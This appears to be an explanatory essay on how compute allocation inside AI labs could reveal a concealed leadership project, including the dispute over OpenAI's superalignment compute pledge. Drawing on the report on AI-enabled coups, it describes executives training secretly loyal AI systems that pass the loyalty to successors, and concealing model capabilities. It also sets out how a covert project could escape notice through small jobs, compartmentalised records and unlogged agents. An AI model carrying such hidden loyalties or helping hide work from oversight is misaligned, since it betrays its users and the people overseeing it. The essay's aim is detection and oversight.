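# Compute allocation inside AI labs as a warning sign of a concealed leadership project

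## How an AI company uses its compute, and why a mismatch could matter

Compute is the chip capacity that a company uses to train and run AI systems. The developers of the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a limited amount, and their leaders decide how much goes to training new models, experiments, safety research and paying customers. Leaders also describe those decisions to their staff and sometimes to the public. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give one safety team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then.

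A company's chip use may differ from what its leaders have said for many ordinary reasons. A more unusual reason would be a covert project, meaning work that leaders hide from most of their own staff and from the company's oversight bodies. There is no confirmed case of an AI company's leaders using a covert project to gain power for themselves. But such a project would need chips, and those chips couldn't be used for anything else at the same time. A gap between what leaders have said and how the company uses its chips might therefore reveal the project.

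### Three ways of counting

A chip-hour is one chip at a company's disposal for one hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and researchers state the size of a training run as a total number of these. The remaining unit is money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, connect the three in one equation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

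Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip could perform per second, about 989 trillion for the Nvidia H800 chips in Denain and Wu's calculation. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a job achieves in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the terms before the price give the number of chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the body of the article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix.

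Such figures can be very imprecise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, a model of early 2025, using ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of running time, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give 86 million chip-hours and about $130 million, while the high ends give 396 million chip-hours and about $1.2 billion. For GPT-4o, an earlier model, Epoch AI instead started with an estimate of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and converted it to a dollar figure using assumed values for utilisation and price.

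An activity's share of a company's compute can differ considerably depending on the unit of measurement. If a company spends $100 million on a training run and $100 million on experiments, all at $2 per chip-hour, each activity gets 50 million chip-hours, so the split is even in both money and time. But if the training run achieves 35 percent of peak speed and the experiments 10 percent, on chips like those above, the training run performs about 6.2 × 10^25 operations and the experiments about 1.8 × 10^25, a split of 78 to 22. These numbers are invented, but Denain and Wu point out that experiments do waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Money and chip-hours can also give different splits. If one team uses chips that cost $3 an hour and another uses chips that cost $1.50, equal hours produce a two-to-one split in spending.

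A promise of "20 percent of compute" is ambiguous unless it specifies the unit. An observer who compares a promise in one unit with a record in another can find a mismatch where there is none.

Analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. The estimate covers the capacity OpenAI uses, most of which it rents from cloud providers.

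### What the chips do all day

Outsiders tend to divide an AI company's compute between training and inference, which is running an existing model. "Research compute" is a better term for the first category because it includes several activities. The most visible is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that the company releases. Denain and Wu include in this run both pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves.

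Before a company commits to a final training run, it does experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work. Some are small, and others, called derisking runs, are rehearsals for the final run. Companies also use existing models to generate synthetic training data for new ones, which is technically inference but serves research. They also train some models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, all of this together cost more than the final runs at each of the three companies they examined.

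Inference serves customers, who use a chatbot or connect their own software to the model. It also serves the company itself, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) write code and run experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that this internal use will grow until research automation dominates the leading company's compute. In that forecast, running the AI researchers takes only 5 to 10 percent of the compute, while their experiments take 35 percent and synthetic data another 20. The projection is speculative, but it indicates why "inference" may soon be a poor label for a budget line, since an agent that designs and supervises an experiment uses compute for both inference and the experiment itself.

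The labels for compute spending are already unclear. Press reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending gave separate figures for "training" compute and "research" compute, but Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it added them together.

These uses leave very different traces for an outsider to detect. A final training run ends in a product that anyone can try, and customer inference brings in revenue. Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and the work of internal agents leave nothing that an outsider can easily match to the chips used. A project that leaders wanted to hide would be least conspicuous among these latter uses, which also include a lot of ordinary work.

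### Why a hidden project would need chips

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of what such a project might be for. It assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and makes no claim about how many leaders would want to do this. Two of the dangers it describes arise inside an AI company.

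A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system appears to work for its owners or users while it advances someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think a company executive is the most likely beneficiary. In their scenario, a chief executive first replaces human developers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, which a government or army eventually deploys. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a large amount of technical work by people. They worry that AI will come to do that work, though they concede that detection methods will improve as well.

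The other danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI capabilities than everyone else, including their own colleagues. Leaders might demand unmonitored use of the best models, citing productivity or security. They could also conceal how capable those models are.

Both dangers involve how a company allocates its chips, but in different ways. Someone who wants to give a system a secret loyalty must train it in, and would presumably want to check that it survives further training and goes undetected in the company's own tests. If AI agents do this work, they use compute too. Davidson and colleagues argue that activities using large amounts of compute carry a greater risk of producing loyalties that others cannot detect, and suggest requiring more people to approve them. They do not specify how much compute counts as large.

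Compute is more directly connected to exclusive access, because a model's capability depends on how much compute it has while it works. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 model o1, whose score on a competition mathematics test rose from around 20 percent to around 80 percent when it had more compute to reason with. Two people with the same model but very different allocations therefore have different capabilities. Compute also determines how many copies of a model can run. Davidson and colleagues take an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 operations per second by 2030, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain performs, 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers, and one percent of its compute could run between 10,000 and 100 million. The range is very wide,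 but even 10,000 workers would be a larger staff than a conspirator could hope to recruit in secret.

Conspiracies have usually needed many willing helpers, any of whom might talk. AI could replace those helpers, but it would still need chips, which is another reason to watch compute. Davidson and colleagues observe that senior figures have significant influence over where the chips go and may be able to direct more of them to their own projects. They therefore ask, as one of several proposals for oversight, that AI companies share information on who uses AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate use and act on it.

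Hadshar herself doubts that this information will be available. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, she said she expected "by default very low transparency on what's going on", and that it would not be easy to find out who has the most compute. She was explaining why powerful people outside the AI companies might fail to resist a concentration of power that harms them, so her remark is about comparing companies or governments from a distance. The interviewer, Qureshi, summarises it more broadly as low transparency into "compute allocation". But employees may well know something that outsiders don't about how a company divides its chips internally, which is a different matter from how many it has.

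### From a mismatch to a suspicion

Spelled out, the inference from a mismatch to a covert project goes roughly as follows.

1. Leaders state what compute is for, and perhaps in what share.
2. Compute is scarce, so whatever one project uses, others must do without.
3. A covert project uses compute.
4. Therefore the real allocation departs from the stated one: some announced priority receives less than its share, or some compute has no known purpose.
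5. Someone who knows both the statement and the allocation may notice, and may suspect a covert project.

The premise that compute is scarce is sound in general but less firm than it looks. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI judges that a faster build-out would take dramatic economic changes, so no company can get more chips whenever it wants. Yet individual companies' stocks of chips have grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If a company's stock quadruples, a team can receive twice as many chips as before while its share of the total halves, and it may not feel deprived. A covert project could draw its compute from that growth. Some companies also have spare capacity at times. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents some of its capacity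 to Anthropic and Google.

Even if compute is scarce, a mismatch can expose a concealed project only if someone can see how the chips are really divided, and the leaders who control the allocation may also control who sees it. Automation makes this worse. In the scenario that most troubles Davidson and colleagues, AI systems have replaced the employees who might have questioned a loss of chips.

A covert project may be too small to produce a visible mismatch. A thousand H100-equivalents would be about 0.06 percent of OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025, far below the uncertainty in any outside estimate. Insiders might do no better. Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff frequently fine-tune models (train a finished model a little further) during normal research, so one more such job would not stand out by its size. The absence of a visible mismatch is therefore weak evidence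 that there is no covert project.

A real mismatch can also have an ordinary cause. A product might sell better than expected, so that chips leaders had promised to researchers go to serving customers instead. A data centre might open late, or a large experiment might fail and have to start again. The risk in these cases is a false accusation, and a company that has had a few of those may start to ignore warnings. Hadshar raised a similar difficulty about powerful people in general. She was not sure how easy it would be, even for people paying attention, to tell normal amounts of corruption and collusion from the beginnings of a permanent loss of power.

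## How compute is budgeted and recorded inside a lab, and who can see the records

Whether anyone inside a company would notice a diversion of chips depends on which records they can see. Contracts and invoices show how much capacity the company has. Allocations show which teams may use it, and the software that runs the machines logs what each job used. To check a leader's statement about compute, an employee would ideally compare it with all of these records. But different departments keep them, and probably only a handful of people can see them all.

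### From contract to team budget

Companies have to commit to buying compute long before they know exactly what they will need it for. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute. In a May 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said the company considers a range of scenarios for the next one to two years and works backwards to the amount of compute to buy. He said a company goes out of business if it buys too much, and can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier if it buys too little.

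Anthropic uses its compute for model development, its own employees' work and customers. In the Invest Like the Best episode *Krishna Rao* (2026), Rao said the company reserves a minimum amount for model development, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. Each team explains what it would do with the remaining compute, and the group discusses the likely return. The publisher's description of the episode mentions daily meetings for this purpose, though the interviewer said Anthropic had held them "at one point".

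Anthropic can also change the division quickly. It uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably, and over several years it has built orchestration software that sends each piece of work to suitable machines. The same chips may train a model at one time and serve customers at another. A contract for the chips reveals little about how they are used, and any figure for the division is accurate only for the period it covers.

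The most detailed description of OpenAI's system comes from people who were unhappy with it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the superalignment team, the safety team to which OpenAI had promised the 20 percent. They said OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more for a new project between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their budget. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed refusals to the superalignment team, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Since a successful flex request changes a team's share mid-quarter, the budget alone would not show how much compute each team had by the end of the quarter.

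In the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said compute allocation is one of the times when leaders have to ask whether chips and people are working on the highest priorities. OpenAI has separate research organisations, one for pre-training, one for reinforcement learning, and one for alignment and post-training. Leaders include perhaps three to five bets from each organisation in the main research plan and give the big ones large blocks of compute. Managers also receive flexible pools of compute, which they can assign to anything they believe in or use to "fudge with the allocations that we prescribe".

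These pools may not be the same as the flex compute of 2024. Kahn's sources described a team applying to senior leaders for extra chips, whereas Chen's managers already have a reserve and decide for themselves how to use it. Chen said that OpenAI was becoming more directive about compute, but also that he disliked micromanaging his managers. If his account is right, OpenAI deliberately lets managers depart from the central plan, so a gap between planned and actual use would be normal.

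Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is responsible for the supply of compute. According to Fortune (2025), his role includes building and managing the company's chips, data centres and software. At the launch of GPT-5.5, he told an interviewer that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation". Employees therefore have a strong reason to watch their own share, whether or not they care about oversight.

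Google Brain, one of Google's two former AI labs, allocated chips through an internal market, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Each researcher received credits to buy chips at a price that varied with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that people who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Researchers also compete with Google's search and cloud businesses for the same chips.

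An internal market probably spreads some information that a central budget doesn't. When the price of chips suddenly rises, every buyer can see that demand has gone up, though not who is behind it. Under a central budget, researchers may learn only what their own team has received, but they will still notice a large enough change. Dai said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, which caused some people to abandon their work. Those researchers had an explanation for losing their chips, but researchers can notice that chips have gone elsewhere much more easily than they can check what they are being used for.

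### From budget to job record

A team uses its budget by running jobs, each of which is a program with a request for the machines it needs. Software called a scheduler decides when and where each job runs. AI companies reveal little about their schedulers. However, there is public documentation for Slurm, a scheduler common on academic clusters (large groups of connected machines), and it shows what a company could record.

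Under Slurm, a user submits a job and states how many machines it needs and for how long. The job's usage counts against an account, which typically represents a team or project, and administrators can set quotas on each account's usage. When users want more machines than are free, the scheduler ranks the waiting jobs by priority and starts each one when suitable machines become available. According to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the official documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the software can keep records of running and finished jobs in a text file or a database. It can also report on all the jobs in a chosen period. The amount of detail it stores depends on the settings.

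An older version of the manual, which LinuxCertif reproduces, lists more than 50 fields for these records. They include the user, the account, the job's name, the machines it ran on, its priority, when it was submitted, started and ended, and whether it succeeded. The newer version in DOKK's *sacct* also has fields for energy consumption and for comments by users and administrators. Another field shows allocated resources, which can include the number of GPUs.

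Such a record makes it easy to calculate chip-hours. Suppose a team has a budget of 1,000 chips for a 13-week quarter, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. If one of its researchers runs a job on 512 chips for 72 hours, the job uses 36,864 chip-hours, about 1.7 percent of the budget. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $74,000. Anyone with access to the record can see who ran the job, when, and under which account.

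They can't see why a job was run, because no field in the older list records its purpose. A user can put something informative in the job name or a comment, but both are free text, and "test 14" may mean nothing to anyone but its author. The fields also don't cover the training data or the behaviour that a researcher wants the model to learn. For that, an observer would need the code, the data, the research notes or a conversation with the researcher. Two fine-tuning jobs of the same size can leave almost identical records even if one corrects a model's grammar and the other changes whose interests the model serves.

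A record of chip-hours also leaves out utilisation. An internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the company's utilisation at around 11 percent, according to a person who saw the data and spoke to The Information. xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time. At 11 percent utilisation, they would perform about as many useful operations as 157,000 of the same chips at 35 percent, but a scheduler log could still show all 500,000 as busy.

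Even the broad categories are hard to apply to individual jobs. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, described the company's models as essentially in constant training. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said. Rao similarly called reinforcement learning basically inference with a reward function. Two honest employees could put the same job in different categories, and that alone could make a total based on their labels differ from a leader's statement.

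Slurm is only one example, and companies may record more or less than it does. Datadog's *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI*, a talk about OpenAI's earlier systems, describes containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), Kubernetes (software for managing containers across many machines) and tools for managing the machines themselves. Anthropic built its own orchestration layer. A company that argues so intensely over chips probably records who used them, but this is an inference. It is also unclear how long the records last. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* explains that Slurm can automatically delete old records on a schedule, so someone who starts looking a year later may find that the records for the relevant period are gone.

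### What each observer can see

How much an ordinary researcher can see depends largely on privacy settings. In *Is there bug in PrivateData=jobs option of slurmdbd?*, taleintervenor (2021) describes a cluster where ordinary users could see everyone else's job records, although the administrators had set a privacy option in one of the two relevant configuration files. When they set it in the other file too, users could no longer see even their own jobs. In *Ticket 22353*, kmorimoto (2025) found that the settings at another site hid other people's job records but still let any user produce a report of everyone's usage. HPC Wiki recommends hiding accounts, users, usage, jobs and events from ordinary users as a starting point.

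None of these examples comes from an AI company, but they show that administrators restrict job records for ordinary privacy reasons, so it isn't suspicious in itself that an employee can't look up another team's jobs. The examples also show that administrators can hide individual jobs without hiding totals. The totals may be more useful to someone interested in a company's priorities, since they can show, without exposing anyone's experiments, that an unfamiliar account has used a lot of compute.

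Researchers who can't see other people's records still know what their own team is doing, roughly how much compute it has and how long its jobs wait. They also talk to each other. But they may hesitate to question the people who control their chips. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that researchers at top labs work on language models even when their real interests lie elsewhere, because work on a lab's main model brings "the carrot of compute" and promotion, while others may get no chips at all. Depending on leaders for compute could plausibly also discourage someone from asking about a senior leader's unexplained project.

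Team leads see more, and can change some of what they see. Slurm has a role called coordinator, usually held by the manager of an account. SchedMD recommends giving it only to a trusted person, since a coordinator can add users, change limits and cancel jobs within the account. A team lead with this role would normally know what the team's larger jobs were for, and would be among the first to notice a cut in the team's budget. How much team leads know about other teams depends on how the company allocates compute. If each team makes its case in front of the others, as in the meetings Rao described, the participants would have a fairly good picture of where the chips are supposed to go. If the company's leaders settle each team's budget separately, a team lead might know only their own team's budget.

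The staff who run the scheduler have the widest technical view. According to SchedMD, the job-record command by default shows every user's jobs to the root user, the administrator with full control of the machines. According to the Datadog talk, OpenAI's infrastructure team helps to manage and debug almost all of the software stack. Such staff could notice a large group of machines working for an account they had never heard of. But their job is to keep the machines running, so they may have no reason to ask whether the work matches what the chief executive told the board, and they may never have seen the allocation plan. An infrastructure engineer with the logs and a research manager with the plan might have to compare them to spot a mismatch.

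Finance staff see how much the lab spends on compute. Rao estimates the value of Anthropic's internal use of its models by the revenue that the same compute could earn from customers, which he put at billions of dollars. A finance department can therefore notice that research spending has risen faster than planned, but it is less likely to know what individual jobs were for. If an executive says the extra money went on experiments for the next model, finance staff can check the amount far more easily than they can check whether the explanation is true.

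Public sources contain very little information about what security staff can see. Security staff presumably manage access to systems and data, in which case they would know that a restricted group existed and who was in it, even if they did not know what it was doing. They might also enforce the restriction. Part of their job is protecting the company's secrets from spies and competitors, so they would need a reason beyond secrecy itself to treat a secret project as a problem.

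Directors probably depend on what executives tell them. OpenAI was an exception until November 2023, because its board included two people with direct knowledge of the work. Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist and co-led the superalignment team, and Greg Brockman was the company's president. Both lost their seats when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him. Directors who don't work at the company can ask for a breakdown of its compute use, but they need to know to ask, and the answer will come from people who report to the chief executive.

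A cloud provider knows how much capacity a customer has rented and can presumably observe whether the machines are working, but it may not know what they are being used for. Hoeschele's remark about training and inference came after Clay Magouyrk, co-chief executive of Oracle, asked him at a public event how OpenAI divides its compute between the two. Perhaps Magouyrk already knew and asked for the audience's benefit, so his question is only slight evidence about what providers can see. A provider also sees only the part of a customer's compute that it supplies itself. Anthropic moves work so freely between different kinds of chip that no single supplier could work out from its own records how the company divides its compute. Google makes its own chips and runs its own cloud, so an outside provider could observe little of its compute.

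### What a restricted project takes away

AI companies have good reasons to limit who knows about a project, since someone might steal a new training method or leak a product plan. Some safety researchers want companies to restrict access further. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that companies give staff different levels of access to their most advanced internal systems, based on what their work requires and perhaps on security clearance. It also proposes two internal bodies to supervise how the company uses these systems.

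Such restrictions make oversight harder. If only twenty people can use a powerful system, fewer people can misuse it, but fewer can notice if one of the twenty does. One of the two scenarios that most concern Stix and colleagues is that AI progress inside a company could let it accumulate power undetected. The supervisory bodies they propose would help only if their members could see the restricted work themselves, independently of the people running it.

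It is hard to establish how often, or how completely, companies wall off projects from their own staff. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use AI internally, and quote the International AI Safety Report's judgement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Rao mentioned that Anthropic's employees sometimes use models the company has not released. This keeps the models from outsiders, but it doesn't show that any group at Anthropic keeps its work from colleagues.

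We can therefore only infer how compartmentalisation would affect what the observers described above can see. It would probably hide the project's purpose first, since only members would have its documents and code. A stricter version would also remove the project's jobs from the records that other staff can search. In either case, finance staff would still see the cost of the chips, other teams would still be unable to use them, and at least some administrators would have to keep the machines working. Total capacity is also much harder to hide from employees than a project's purpose, because so many people help to buy, install and run the hardware.

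Compartmentalisation would affect unattributed compute (compute that the observer in question can't match to known work) very differently from person to person, with the largest effect for people who could otherwise account for nearly all of it. Imagine a company with 500,000 chips, of which 20,000 belong to a restricted project. The infrastructure staff know roughly what 450,000 chips are for, and another 30,000 are idle or broken, so the remaining 20,000 stand out. A researcher in the same company knows what 50,000 chips are for, which leaves 450,000 unattributed whether or not the restricted project exists. Compartmentalisation would hardly change what this researcher can see.

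Even the infrastructure staff can't conclude from 20,000 unattributed chips that there is a covert project. Leaders may be hiding a new product from competitors with the board's full knowledge. The logs don't record what the board knows, so the staff would have to ask someone.

### When AI agents do the work

So far this account has assumed that a person submits each job and knows why, but that is becoming less true. Anthropic reported about 30,000 AI agents running at a time on its main internal platform in 2026. Its model Claude now writes most of the company's code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents also work for longer without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, which found that the model Claude Mythos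 Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

An agent that works for 16 hours on a research question might run many experiments. The employee who gave it the question may know the overall goal and read a summary at the end without ever looking at the individual jobs. If the agent assigns work to other agents, the employee's knowledge is even less direct. The scheduler could accurately record the employee as the owner of every job, but investigators could no longer rely on the owner to know what a particular job was for. This is an inference from how agents work. Anthropic's reports cover code and the length of tasks, and do not measure how well employees understand their agents' use of compute.

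Using agents would also make a secret project harder for colleagues to notice. When human researchers join one, their colleagues tend to see that several good people have changed teams and stopped talking about their work. A project staffed mainly by agents needs few or no transfers. Its chip use could look like part of the company's general internal use of AI, which is large and growing. Anthropic's finance staff can put a value on that use as a whole, but it consists of a huge number of tasks that employees have set for many different reasons.

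Agents can produce much better records than people do. An agent usually receives its instructions in writing, and a company can store them along with each step the agent takes. The instructions often state the purpose of the work, which scheduler records lack. Nobody could read the output of 30,000 agents, but another AI system could search it for large jobs with no clear connection to an approved project and send them to a human reviewer. The company might then understand its compute use better than it did when people did all the work. That would depend on whether the company's leaders could exempt their own agents from the logging or decide what the reviewer sees.

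## What became of the 20 percent OpenAI promised its superalignment team

The best-known gap between what an AI company said about compute and what a team received arose before agents did so much of the work. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to research led by a new safety team. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and people close to the team said it had never received anything like that amount. They knew because they had asked for chips and OpenAI's leaders had refused. The pledge's exact terms are less clear, and on some readings OpenAI still has time to keep it.

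### The pledge

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement dated 5 July 2023. Superalignment was the company's name for the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge of a new team to do so. The announcement was published in the company's name on its website, but it credits Sutskever and Leike as its writers, so the people who would lead the work wrote the text that promised them the chips.

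OpenAI's announcement stated the promise twice. The opening paragraph introduced the team and then said OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, the announcement promised the same 20 percent, to be used "over the next four years", for work on aligning superintelligence. It called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". The first version sounds like a grant to one team, while the second sounds more like a budget for a problem, with the team as the main recipient but not the only one.

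OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Researchers would first have to develop a way to train the system and check that it behaved as intended. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment. Most of the compute would presumably have been used later, once there was an automated researcher to run.

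Much of the public discussion left out the words "to date". Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company hadn't bought yet. OpenAI's compute was growing very quickly, so a fifth of what it had in July 2023 was much less than a fifth of what it would have later.

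### The reported shortfall

Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, a few days after the news that Sutskever was leaving. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would move them to other work.

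In the passages Kahn quotes, Leike complained of a compute shortage but did not mention the 20 percent. Kahn linked the shortage to that promise in Fortune four days later. All of his half-dozen anonymous sources said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and senior leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute.

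One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never clearly set out how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. A team that doesn't know how much compute it is due in a given quarter will find it hard to show that it has received too little.

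Despite the shortage, the team published a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But the source who described the confusion over the calculation said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board fired and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the firing and had given Altman the news. He publicly regretted his part in it, but he never returned to work after Altman did, and sources said he had no further role in directing the team. They also said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure compute for it. One source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

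Both accounts could be partly right, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and then received even fewer. If the shortage began in November, the team may simply have lost its most powerful advocate in a leadership crisis, but if it began in July, OpenAI failed to deliver even while one of the team's leaders was chief scientist and sat on the board. The team's quarterly budgets would probably show when the shortage began, but OpenAI has not published them.

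OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Neither did Bob McGrew or Mira Murati, the executives his sources had linked to the refusals. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on making future models safe. In Kahn's account, they did not deny the shortage or mention the 20 percent.

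In September 2024 William Saunders, who had left OpenAI after three years on its technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that the superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Like Leike, he gave no figure for the shortage.

According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, the team's share of compute was only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, reports that researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and that OpenAI disputes this. The dispute is about why the team had poor hardware and doesn't address the 1 to 2 percent figure.

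Tech Brew does not give the unit or the period for the 1 to 2 percent it reports, and the unit matters when the chips are old. In a hypothetical case, a team gets 2 percent of a company's chip-hours, but its chips are a third as fast as everyone else's. It then gets only about 0.7 percent of the company's computing operations, even if it uses its chips as efficiently as others do. If the reported share refers to chip-hours, the superalignment team's share of computing power was probably even smaller than 1 to 2 percent.

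None of this evidence includes an internal budget or a record of the team's computing jobs. Kahn's sources all knew the team's work, so they may have shared a grievance or got their information from the same colleagues. Still, they agreed on the main point, and two former employees openly described the same shortage, so the team very likely received much less than a fifth. When OpenAI responded publicly, it mostly addressed the separate question of whether the compute had been meant for that team at all.

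### OpenAI's later account of the promise

On 22 July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), cites the original announcement and Kahn's article. But the question omits that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, and it refers to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI answered no; if it answered yes, it had only to describe the steps it was taking.

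Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

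The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used for superintelligence alignment elsewhere in the company could reasonably count towards the total. It gives much less support to the idea that all safety work counts. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks. If those efforts had counted towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met part of its promise with work it was already doing.

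How much of the pledge OpenAI could meet in this way depends on what it counts as safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a more recent figure from OpenAI. It describes the extra compute used by new safety monitoring and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If that monitoring added 20 units of compute to every 100 the company used for other purposes, it would account for a sixth of the company's total. Under a broad definition of safety, OpenAI could therefore come most of the way to a fifth without doing any research on superintelligence.

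Neither Bloomberg's account of Kwon's letter nor Altman's post includes a figure for the compute that safety work had actually received. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise as Kwon described it. The shortage in one team doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because other teams could in principle have received the rest.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced sworn testimony about the 20 percent. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Sutskever and Brockman among the witnesses. Altman also testified, and Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati while questioning him. These four people probably know most of what happened to the team's compute, but neither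 Axios nor Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the eighth day in detail, reports any testimony about the 20 percent. The trial lasted three weeks, so someone may have raised it on another day.

The jury did hear evidence about OpenAI's safety teams on the eighth day, from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team that considered the risks of very advanced AI, including the concentration of AI capability in a few companies. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products while she was there. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both her team and the superalignment team. For the superalignment team, that date conflicts with Kahn's May report, which he published within days of the team's disbanding.

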